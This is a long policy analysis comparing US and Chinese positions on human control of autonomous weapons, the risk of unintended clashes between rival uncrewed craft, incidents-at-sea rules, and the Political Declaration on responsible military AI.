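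The research service adds that judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. Before sending the loitering drone over the valley, a commander might study recent pictures, check that there are no refugees on the road and set a 20-minute limit. The drone could then destroy a tank that no person had seen, and the commander would still have exercised judgment over the use of force. The department decides whether that level of judgment was appropriate.

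The directive also doesn't clearly require every weapon to have an abort command. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system covers weapons whether or not an operator can override them. The directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. A strict reader could take this as requiring an off switch, but the principles don't specify that a person must do the deactivating or that it must be possible until impact. If they did, the department would have little reason to include weapons without an override in its definition.

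The main safeguard is the senior review. Before development, the three officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of the risk to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, they check that the training, displays and procedures support that judgment in practice. Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
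- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exempt defensive weapons may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles. A weapon that defended a base by selecting people to shoot would need approval from the three officials, who could grant it. Michael Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, although a mine also goes off without anyone deciding to attack that particular victim.

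Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive does not require this. The official may have been describing practice, since Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. However, it also found no direct statement from the department that ruled out fielding one, and it mentioned an American project for armed autonomous jet skis that might eventually qualify. Even if this is the practice, it gives China little reassurance, because no rule requires it and the Pentagon can change it without announcing anything.

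### The update due in September 2026

The rules may also have changed. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update to the directive by 3 September, and the department must then review the directive every year. As of early December, nothing public shows that the department has issued the update. Vincent, writing about the planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 2 December, does not mention a new version.

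That does not prove that the 2023 text still applies. By law, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the notice goes to the committees, not the public. The department did publish the 2023 version, so keeping its replacement secret would be a departure. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the best public evidence of American policy.

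The administration has given a few hints about what it wants. NSPM-11 calls for an update that ensures the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It doesn't mention human judgment, though it requires controllability and criticises competitors for neglecting human oversight. In January 2026, Hegseth had ordered AI model suppliers to accept "any lawful use", which, according to Arms Control Today, implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. But the Senate committee's draft defence bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A new directive could easily keep that phrase but shorten the tests and reviews that give it practical meaning.

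### China's papers of 2021 and 2022

China set out its position in December 2021 in a paper for members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. China (2021) wrote that AI weapons "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The second requirement is weaker than the first, since a state can make an effort and fail. China also called for people to bear final responsibility, operators to be trained, and states to avoid using technologies prematurely if the consequences could be serious. It added that major powers should not seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, a demand that is harder for Washington to accept.

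In a working paper the following July, China (2022) proposed dividing autonomous weapons into two classes. States would prohibit the "unacceptable" ones and regulate the "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have five basic characteristics:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon carries a large enough charge, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
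3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the operation starts, there is no way to end it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** The weapon kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
5. **Evolution.** It learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics. A drone that killed everyone it found and that nobody could stop would be exempt if its software stayed the same after launch, because it would lack the fifth. The law of war already forbids such a drone because it is indiscriminate. The loitering drone's network learns only before launch, from labelled images, so lacking the fifth characteristic would be enough to exempt it too.

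Armies seem unlikely to want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it could harm their own soldiers. The paper describes the list as "not limited to" these five. If states later added characteristics and a weapon had to have those too, each addition would narrow the ban further. China suggested modelling the ban on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a 1995 agreement, under the same convention, against lasers designed to blind people permanently.

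Under China's test, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must be "always under human control". People must be able to use them securely, reliably and manageably. They must also be able to suspend them at any time, whereas the 2021 paper required only efforts to ensure this. The weapons must comply with the law of war, which means distinguishing fighters from civilians, keeping harm to civilians proportionate and taking precautions. Each country would choose its own way of meeting the test.

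China also supported exchanges between states on reducing the risks of acceptable weapons, through "case studies, scenario workshop, practice exchanges". This may be the most useful part of the paper for the proposal, because it resembles CSET's early steps, which were to compare definitions and best practice, and because neither government would have to give up a weapon to take part.

China's position has changed little in later statements. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs submission to the United Nations, repeats that weapons must be under human control and adds a proposal for testing based on the AI's risk level. It doesn't repeat the demand for suspension at any time, but it refers to the 2021 paper. China's *Working paper* (November 2025) deals largely with landmines and conventional arms control. It supports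 balancing "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and does not restate the five characteristics. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, found no shift in China's position by early 2026. China again used the words "always under human control" in its account of the Shenzhen talks between Trump and Xi in November 2026.

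### The two positions compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be in control | Commanders and operators | "Human beings", with no rank or role specified |
| At what stage | Varies; a commander may exercise enough judgment before launch | "Always", with human involvement throughout the weapon's life cycle |
| Power to stop | The weapon must break off or ask for input if it can't keep to the intended time and area; only supervised weapons must have an operator override | People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time |
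| Who reviews | Lawyers, plus three senior officials for most new autonomous weapons | Each state decides; China discloses little about its own reviews |
| What is banned | No type of weapon under the directive | Under the proposal, weapons with all five characteristics |
| What is public | The 2023 directive, including its definitions and review procedure, but little about how it has worked for particular weapons | Diplomatic papers, but apparently no internal rules for the PLA |

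China's official policy is stricter about stopping a weapon, while US policy is much more specific about who has to check it and for what. But *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report in which officials said that AI weapons and other projects under development did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects included AI for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The directive requires AI weapons to comply with the department's responsible-AI strategy, so such lapses could weaken its safeguards. China has no comparable public audit, so outsiders cannot tell whether its record is better or worse.

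### A drone that can be recalled

If the loitering drone selects which tanks to attack while an operator monitors it through a two-way link and can call it off, the United States classes it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It needs the three officials' approval because hunting tanks in a valley isn't local defence. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, gave the operator more control. According to Just Security, a person largely flew the drone until its final dive, but it could keep pursuing a selected target if the link failed.

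The drone doesn't meet China's definition of an unacceptable weapon, because an operator can intervene and end the attack. Whether it is acceptable depends on how literally one reads the requirement that humans be able to suspend it "at any time". An operator can't stop the drone in the last moments of its dive, and jamming may cut the link for much of the flight. A literal reading would rule out almost any munition, including bullets, which nobody can stop once they are fired.

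China can hardly mean that. It more plausibly means that people must be able to suspend the weapon for as long as this is physically possible. The papers don't explain what the weapon should do if it loses its communications link. A drone that turns back would arguably still be under human control, because it attacks only while somebody can stop it. A drone that continues its mission is harder to defend under China's test, although the commander would probably prefer it in a war.

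### A drone that cannot be recalled

Now suppose the drone has no radio receiver. The commander chooses the area, sets a 20-minute limit, restricts the targets to one model of tank and launches the drone. If it finds no such tank within 20 minutes, it disarms itself. Russia's V2U may be a real example. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, including where radio control is impossible.

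The United States would class this as an autonomous weapon without supervision. The three officials would have to approve it, and they could if the tests, the limits and the legal review satisfied them. The missing receiver would make their decision harder but would not rule out approval.

Under China's proposal, the drone has the first characteristic because it is lethal. It also has the second, as long as choosing its task and launching it don't count as human intervention during the task. It arguably has the third because nobody can end the operation, though a defender could argue that the time limit ends it. It lacks the fourth because it is built to attack only one kind of tank, and the fifth because its software doesn't learn in flight. Since it has at most three of the five characteristics, the ban would not cover it.

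The drone isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. It belongs to neither of China's two classes, and the paper contains no rule for such weapons. A Chinese diplomat could therefore criticise an American drone of this kind as outside human control, and the PLA could field the same drone without violating China's proposed ban.

The American category for a weapon depends on who chose the target, whereas China's test for an acceptable weapon depends heavily on whether someone can stop it. If an operator selects one particular formation of tanks before launch, and a drone can attack only that formation, the Pentagon classifies the drone as semi-autonomous and requires no senior review, even though no one can call it back. The Pentagon's directive treats many "fire and forget" missiles the same way. China's 2022 paper asks states to distinguish "automatic" weapons from autonomous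 ones but defines neither, so it is unclear whether China would apply its test to such missiles.

### Critics of the American position

American critics disagree about what is wrong with the directive. Senator Gallego (2026) thinks the 2023 version set rigorous procedures, and he asked Hegseth how the department would offset the risks of any change that shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment. He told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war.

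Just Security finds the existing standard too vague because "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Department of Defense has also said little about how it reviews specific weapons under the standard, although the department described itself as a "transparent global leader" in responsible policy in its 2023 *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

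CSIS argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone, when the software that commands it may be making the decision. Suppose a program combines reports from many sensors, picks a tank and sends a drone to destroy it. An official who examined only the drone would see that it attacks the target it is given, and might miss that no person chose that target. CSIS wants the directive to cover such software explicitly. It also wants the United States to experiment with autonomy now, rather than hold back, so that it doesn't fall behind Russia.

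The government's main reply is that a fixed level of human involvement would not suit every weapon. This is reasonable, since a crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to act, while a commander planning a drone attack may have hours. The government also argued in a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and endanger fewer civilians. The official who spoke to NOTUS stressed that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are always responsible for using AI lawfully.

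These replies justify a flexible standard, but they don't show how the department applies it. Outsiders would learn more from a single published example of a design that reviewers rejected because it left too little room for human judgment. On paper, Congress gets more information than the public. The department must report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a more recent law requires the department to report any waiver of the directive.

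### Critics of the Chinese position

Mako's main objection in his article for the Lieber Institute is that requiring all five characteristics makes the ban so narrow that it leaves out many of the weapons China is developing, including some that might be bad at telling civilians from fighters. He thinks the human control China describes is closer to supervision than to approval of each attack. He calls China's standard "meaningful human control", a phrase popular among supporters of regulation, but the Chinese papers of 2021 and 2022 don't use it.

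He adds that it can be hard to say who is responsible when a weapon operates mostly on its own, with some human involvement. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires it to review whether new weapons are legal, but it reveals very little about these reviews. Mako acknowledges that other major powers are also secretive about their weapons.

China argues that broad prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence and the peaceful use of the same technology. It wants states to agree on definitions first, and told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that it would support a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". It could also point out that it has at least proposed a ban, while the United States does not support one in any form.

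The two drones show that the demand for definitions is fair. But China's own definitions leave an important weapon unclassified, and in its 2022 paper China encourages others to develop more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. A government that preferred to wait could keep finding the definitions inadequate for years.

### Where a common text is possible

The two governments could already agree that people remain responsible for what AI weapons do, that operators need training, and that weapons should be tested and must comply with the law of war. Their vocabulary also overlaps. The White House wants AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants it "secure, reliable, and controllable". Engineers would still have to agree on what "reliable" covers, as the Chinese reliability standard showed.

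The United States and China could in principle also ban weapons with all five characteristics, because neither is likely to want one, but for the same reason the ban would prevent very little. Washington might still refuse, to avoid setting a precedent for wider bans.

The United States and China could easily sign an agreement to keep weapons "under human control", but they would mean different things by it. An American lawyer could argue that a commander controls the drone that has no receiver by choosing its area, time limit and target. The same drone would fail China's test because nobody can suspend it. The papers also don't specify which human has to be in control. The Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding the army, so it may have its senior leaders in mind more than junior operators.

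The word "autonomous" would cause a less obvious problem, because the two governments define it differently. If an operator steers a drone to a valley and then lets it choose a tank to attack, the drone is autonomous under the American definition but not under the Chinese one, which requires that no person be involved at any point. If each government used its own definition, a joint rule on autonomous weapons would restrict the United States more than China.

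The English version of China's 2022 paper uses "terminate" in the definition of unacceptable weapons and "suspended" in the test for acceptable ones. A drone that stops its attack on command but keeps circling with a live warhead has suspended the operation without terminating it. China labels the English text an unofficial translation, so the difference may be accidental, but negotiators would have to settle which word they meant.

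A text describing what a weapon does would leave less room for such misunderstandings. For example, both governments could agree that an armed drone on a peacetime patrol must fly home if it loses its link. Engineers on each side could test that without first agreeing on what control means. China's proposed scenario workshops would be a suitable place to start, with the two drones as cases. Each delegation could explain whether it would field them, who would have to approve them and what each should do if the link failed 30 seconds before impact, without revealing how its drones work.

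## Unintended engagements between autonomous platforms

An armed drone on patrol may meet a rival's drone that follows different rules. The two can end up shooting at each other even if each behaves exactly as its designers intended. This could happen in the South China Sea, where American and Chinese forces already meet often and both countries plan to send many more uncrewed craft.

Some of these craft will be autonomous and others will have a remote pilot. Rivals cannot tell them apart from a distance because the difference is in the software, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the charity Founders Pledge's notes from an expert workshop. Many remotely piloted craft may also start acting autonomously when they lose their radio link.

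### An invented encounter

Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol boat, both armed and uncrewed, approach each other at night. Each travels at 20 knots, so the gap closes by about 20 metres a second. The rules below are invented, but each has a sensible purpose.

1. At 6 kilometres, the American boat's radar detects the Chinese boat. They would meet in about five minutes.
2. The American boat sends a radio call. Nobody answers, because the Chinese boat has no crew and does not monitor that channel. The American software classifies it as a possible attack boat, since it is silent and on a collision course.
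3. At 2 kilometres, the American boat aims its gun and switches on its fire-control radar, which tracks a target precisely enough to shoot at it. The designers meant this as a warning.
4. The Chinese software treats fire-control radar as a sign of imminent attack. The Chinese boat starts jamming and turns sharply to spoil the American boat's aim.
5. The American software treats jamming by a possible attack boat as a hostile act, and the boat fires. The Chinese boat fires back.

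The last three steps could take a few seconds. The American operator has more than three minutes to step in before them, but sees only a boat that doesn't answer its radio. Once the jamming starts, the operator probably loses the link, and what happens next depends on how the operator's own boat is programmed to act without it. Aircraft leave less time. Two drones flying towards each other at 150 metres a second each would close the same 6 kilometres in 20 seconds.

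A Chinese commander who learns that an autonomous American boat has opened fire can't tell whether an American leader ordered the attack, the software worked as planned, or something broke. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe this problem in CNAS (2021) and add that human crews cause the same doubt when they act without orders. Even if both governments want to stop fighting, they may be unable to recall craft that have lost contact. Similarly, the Battle of New Orleans took place after British and American negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached the armies.

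### Why testing each boat misses the danger

Both navies could have tested their boats thoroughly beforehand. The American boat would pass a test of whether it warns a silent craft coming towards it, and the Chinese boat would pass a test of whether it reacts quickly to fire-control radar. Neither test would include the other boat's real response, so neither would reveal that the warning leads to a fight.

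Testers can simulate the rival's boat, but they have to guess its rules, which the rival keeps secret and may change with every software update. If each boat chooses among ten responses and acts three times in an encounter, there are a million possible sequences. Nearly all may be harmless, but the testers don't know which ones the real boat could produce.

Horowitz and Scharre point out that even fairly simple algorithms have interacted in complex ways, in financial markets and elsewhere. In 2011, two sellers on Amazon used pricing programs for the same book about flies. One program set its price just below the other's, while the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first. Each rule made some commercial sense alone, but together they raised the price to more than $23 million.

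A rival may also provoke a reaction on purpose. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, mentions this possibility in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). A navy could send a boat straight at an uncrewed vessel to learn how its software responds. Such encounters would be more dangerous than average because the navy would be testing the limits of the software's rules.

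### How much one side can do alone

A simple calculation shows how far each side's safety depends on the other's reliability. The numbers are again invented. Suppose American and Chinese craft meet 2,000 times a year, and each side's craft wrongly attacks in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If *a* and *b* are the two error rates and *n* is the number of encounters, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is:

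1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ × (1 − *b*)ⁿ

| American craft wrongly attacks in | Chinese craft wrongly attacks in | Chance of at least one mistaken attack a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10,000 encounters | 1 of 10,000 encounters | 33% |
| 1 of 100,000 | 1 of 10,000 | 20% |
| none | 1 of 10,000 | 18% |
| 1 of 100,000 | 1 of 100,000 | 4% |

The United States could cut the risk from 33 to 20 per cent by making its own craft ten times more reliable. But even a perfect American fleet would leave a risk of 18 per cent, because Chinese craft would still make mistakes. To get down to 4 per cent, the United States needs China to improve as well, and China likewise needs the United States to improve. Each side therefore has an interest in the other's reliability, at least in peacetime, though in a war it would probably want the other's weapons to fail.

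Neither side could easily prove that it had reached such rates. Even to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one mistake in 10,000 encounters, testers would need nearly 30,000 encounters without a mistake. Because craft with the same software may share a flaw, years might also pass without an incident before several occurred in a week.

More importantly, the calculation leaves out fights like the invented one, in which neither boat malfunctioned. Suppose such fights happen in another 1 of every 10,000 encounters. Even after both sides became ten times more reliable, the chance of at least one unwanted attack would still be about 21 per cent. More testing at home would not remove this part of the risk. The two sides would have to agree on how their craft behave when they meet, or at least tell each other how their own craft will behave.

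### RAND's war game

Yuna Wong and her colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a war game to explore this kind of risk in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future in which China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that they wanted to know whether conflicts can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed.

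The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, gives a move-by-move account. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system advising its commanders. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. Next, the Chinese side followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of this move, and the blockade failed.

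China then tried to keep Japanese civilian ships in port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt Chinese submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, which caused the first deaths. Wong recalled that it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

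Wong and her colleagues concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. They also thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve.

The account shows two other routes to escalation. China could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft without killing anyone, which made the early attacks seem low-stakes, and the Americans misread what China wanted. The sinking of the submarine looks more like a choice by frustrated players than an accident between machines. The game is therefore better evidence of misjudgment involving uncrewed craft than of the rapid exchange in the hypothetical encounter.

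RAND examined how the risk of escalation varied with whether people or machines made decisions and whether people or machines were exposed to attack. The risk seemed lowest when people made the decisions and mostly machines were exposed, which roughly described the American and Japanese side. It seemed highest when machines made the decisions and people were exposed, as on the Chinese side. But the American and Japanese approach left the two allies reacting to China's moves. A military may conclude from this that keeping people in charge is safer but means giving up the initiative.

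This was one exploratory game, and other players might have chosen differently. Its designers also had to imagine how future AI would behave. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers some contrary evidence, finding that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals had little effect on how people judged the risk of escalation. However, that finding doesn't show what happens when two programmed craft meet.

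### Incidents with uncrewed craft

There appears to be no public case of rivals' autonomous craft fighting each other by accident in peacetime. In the known incidents, people have interfered with uncrewed craft. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) describes how a Russian fighter hit an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023, after dumping fuel and flying in front of it. The drone was lost. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that Russian pilots have also harassed MQ-9s over Syria.

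Similarly, in December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. The most dangerous case was probably in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

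These cases suggest that governments can tolerate the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew. Shugart thinks this could make uncrewed craft useful in a crisis, because a government could destroy one to show its anger without starting a war. But the same reasoning makes such attacks more tempting, and in RAND's game they led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. The incidents also provide little evidence about autonomous craft, since people made the decisions in all of them.

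### What Chinese specialists write about escalation

*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and the future of war. Most of their authors worked for the PLA or the defence industry. Nearly every article that discussed escalation predicted that AI would make it harder to control.

Their reasons match parts of the invented encounter. They worried that operations would move too fast, that machines would make unpredictable decisions, and that soldiers would lose control of autonomous systems. Experts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that military AI would "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Others warned that autonomous systems could push both sides towards "infinite escalation". Some expected that countries in a race would field systems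 before testing them properly. Several feared that a conventional clash could turn nuclear.

These articles are not official guidance, and they disagree with official Chinese thinking, which holds that China can control a crisis and even benefit from one. Bresnick found no sign that the leadership was about to change its mind. Chinese officials cut off military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and did not take the American defence secretary's calls after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Some Chinese specialists would therefore understand the case for rules on encounters, but it is unclear whether they can persuade the people who would have to approve them.

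### Whether existing rules cover uncrewed craft

The best-known rules for encounters between rival forces are in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of harassment and near misses. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that naval staffs negotiated it in two sessions of nine days each, keeping the talks practical and away from political attention. The agreement restricts dangerous manoeuvres and provides for regular consultation. Ships must also use agreed signals to show their actions and intentions, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016).

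China is not a party to the agreement, which also doesn't protect uncrewed aircraft. Shugart notes that the Russian fighter's behaviour over the Black Sea would have violated it if the American drone had carried a crew.

Two later agreements include China. In April 2014, more than 20 Pacific countries accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code is not binding, and Rajagopalan (2014) reported in *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* that military officers described it as no more than a "rules of the road" manual. That November, the United States and China announced a memorandum on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet.

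Shugart reads both texts as excluding uncrewed warships. The problem goes back to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which requires a warship to be "manned by a crew who are under regular naval discipline" (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has nearly the same wording. The 2014 memorandum takes its definition of a military vessel from the 1982 convention and the naval code.

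Even if the definition were wider, parts of the memorandum would make little sense for a boat without a crew. Commanders are supposed to avoid shining lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel. The memorandum has no rule against blinding an uncrewed boat's sensors or jamming its control link, though jamming removed the operator's last chance to intervene in the invented encounter. It also assumes that ships can reach each other on the usual radio channels, which uncrewed craft may not monitor.

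The rules are less clear for aircraft. The naval code mentions uncrewed aircraft, but Shugart thinks it would need updating for fully autonomous ones. The United States and China added a supplement on air encounters in 2015. It was meant to prevent collisions like the one in 2001 between a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane, according to VERA Files' *U.S., China agree to avoid unintended war*. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for days. Shugart finds the supplement ambiguous about uncrewed aircraft and says it gives little guidance on how two of them should avoid each other.

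Some lawyers would give uncrewed vessels the status of warships anyway. A 2023 Defense One article by the lawyers who wrote the *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare, says that states may commission uncrewed warships with the usual immunity and rights of navigation. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* that the US Navy's legal handbook treats uncrewed craft as ships in at least some circumstances and that Britain registered 23 of them as vessels in 2021, but they found no common international definition. The general rules against collisions also require a look-out "by sight and hearing", and it isn't settled whether cameras and a remote operator are enough.

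Winning this argument would help a navy claim the right to sail an uncrewed boat through a strait, but the rules on sensors, jamming and radio contact would still be missing.

Better rules wouldn't end incidents either. China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) predicted that some incidents would still happen because the memorandum left the countries' fundamental differences unresolved, and Chinese warships have since made several dangerously close passes. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement has a better record. Collisions and near misses became rarer and less severe after it, although Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s.

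### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggested examining an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, without endorsing it. Governments would agree on how autonomous craft should behave near other countries' forces, share some information before sending them to disputed areas, and keep a military channel open for questions, perhaps with a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding.

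Its main attraction is that a rival could check much of it. Anyone nearby can see whether a boat keeps its distance, even though they can't read its software from another ship. The paper also looks for rules that a country would hurt itself by breaking. One is a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous craft fire only when fired at. If every navy followed it and nothing malfunctioned, no autonomous craft would start a fight.

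But a shoot-second rule is among the hardest to check. Shugart's later report for CNAS lists the rules that craft follow in an emergency among the things outsiders can't readily verify. Navies would also have to agree on what counts as an attack, since the jamming that the American boat responded to in the invented encounter was arguably one. In naval missile warfare, the side that strikes effectively first tends to win, so waiting to be hit could be very damaging. The rule could even make an accident worse, since a mistaken shot by one craft would lead the other to return fire.

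Horowitz and Scharre also considered marking craft with paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. Fighter pilots similarly tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. The opponent can see those missiles, but would have to trust that a light meaning "autonomous" was accurate. A foreign crew could also easily misread the light, since operators have sometimes misunderstood the modes of their own weapons. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

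Shugart proposes a more limited signal, which a government would use to announce that it has lost effective control of a craft. From such a signal, the Chinese commander could have learned that no American leader had ordered the attack. But a government could also use it to excuse an attack it had ordered. And the signal would not have helped until after the invented encounter, because both boats were working as designed.

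A third idea is to keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that several countries claim. Agreement is hardest in the places where this would help most, because a government that keeps its boats out of disputed waters may appear to be giving up its claim or its freedom of navigation. Shugart's milder version would let uncrewed craft enter some areas only if they were unarmed. Either military could announce such an area during a crisis without accepting a permanent limit.

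Horowitz and Scharre also raise a historical objection. Before the First World War, the law required warships to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew. Submarines had to surface to do this, which exposed them to attack, and they soon began sinking ships without warning. A rule for autonomous craft would probably fail in the same way if obeying it meant losing a battle. CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested possible rules in a tabletop exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030, and Shugart concluded that governments might set them aside in a full-blown crisis. The rules would mainly help by making such a crisis less likely.

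He would start with an American declaration, preferably with allies, that the existing rules apply to uncrewed craft, followed by minor amendments agreed with China. The two countries could then agree on radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, a promise not to blind their sensors or control systems, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard. Either side could suspend all of this except the nuclear ban.

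Shugart told Breaking Defense that with a unilateral declaration "the US likely isn't giving away much", because it would probably program its craft to behave that way in any case. His argument comes closest in the debate to the idea of cooperation without concessions, but it is a little too optimistic. If American boats always give way, a rival that knows this can push them out of an area by sailing at them. Shugart also acknowledges that an American declaration might make China more suspicious. And as the calculation showed, one side's good behaviour does not prevent the other side's mistakes.

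China's attitude may be the biggest obstacle. Shugart believes Chinese officials treat military hotlines as a reward for good American behaviour, and deliberately make encounters feel risky to discourage American operations near China. A government with that aim has less reason to make its drones predictable. However, in February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

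Neither government appears to have adopted such an agreement in 2025 or 2026. *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief from December 2025, still called for confidence-building measures between the United States and China on new military technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (March 2026), Horowitz still described the incidents agreement as a possibility. He thinks it could build on the two countries' existing talks about maritime incidents, where Shugart would also begin negotiating.

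## The Political Declaration on military AI and China's absence from it

Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft have only been proposed, but dozens of governments have endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a more general text on testing and controlling military AI. American officials drafted it largely from their own rules, presented it at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. China has not endorsed it. The Declaration is therefore a rough test of whether rivals could agree on practices their armed forces want anyway.

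The Declaration is not a treaty. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, write that it neither changes endorsing states' existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration, and he and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, wrote their commentary partly to promote it. The commentary is a good guide to what Washington intended, but not to the Declaration's weaknesses.

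### What endorsing states agree to do

The Declaration has ten measures. Six of them cover the practices described in earlier sections, and the Pentagon already had a version of each.

| Subject | What states should do | Existing American practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use military AI lawfully | The Pentagon's law-of-war programme and the legal reviews in its directive on autonomous weapons |
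| Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | The three officials' review under the directive |
| Training | Train those who use or approve a system to understand its limits and resist automation bias | The directive's requirements for training and procedures |
| Testing (two measures) | Define each system's uses, test it rigorously within them throughout its life, and check that updates have not degraded critical safety features | The directive's testing rules, which contain the same phrase about safety features |
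| Safeguards | Be able to detect unintended consequences and respond, for example by deactivating a system | The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI |

Under the other four measures, states should have their armed forces adopt the principles, take appropriate care, minimise unintended bias and keep records that their own defence staff can audit. The measure on bias is also American in origin. Steene and Jenks trace it to the Pentagon's ethical principles and note that NATO has a very similar one.

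The United States therefore had almost nothing to change at home. The Declaration is looser than the directive in several places. It sets no limits on how long or over what area a weapon may operate, and it lets each government decide which systems have high consequences. It omits the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", although its introduction mentions a "responsible human chain of command and control". An endorsing state could probably field the drone without a radio receiver, because the Declaration gives deactivation only as an example of a safeguard, and the drone's 20-minute timer might also qualify as one.

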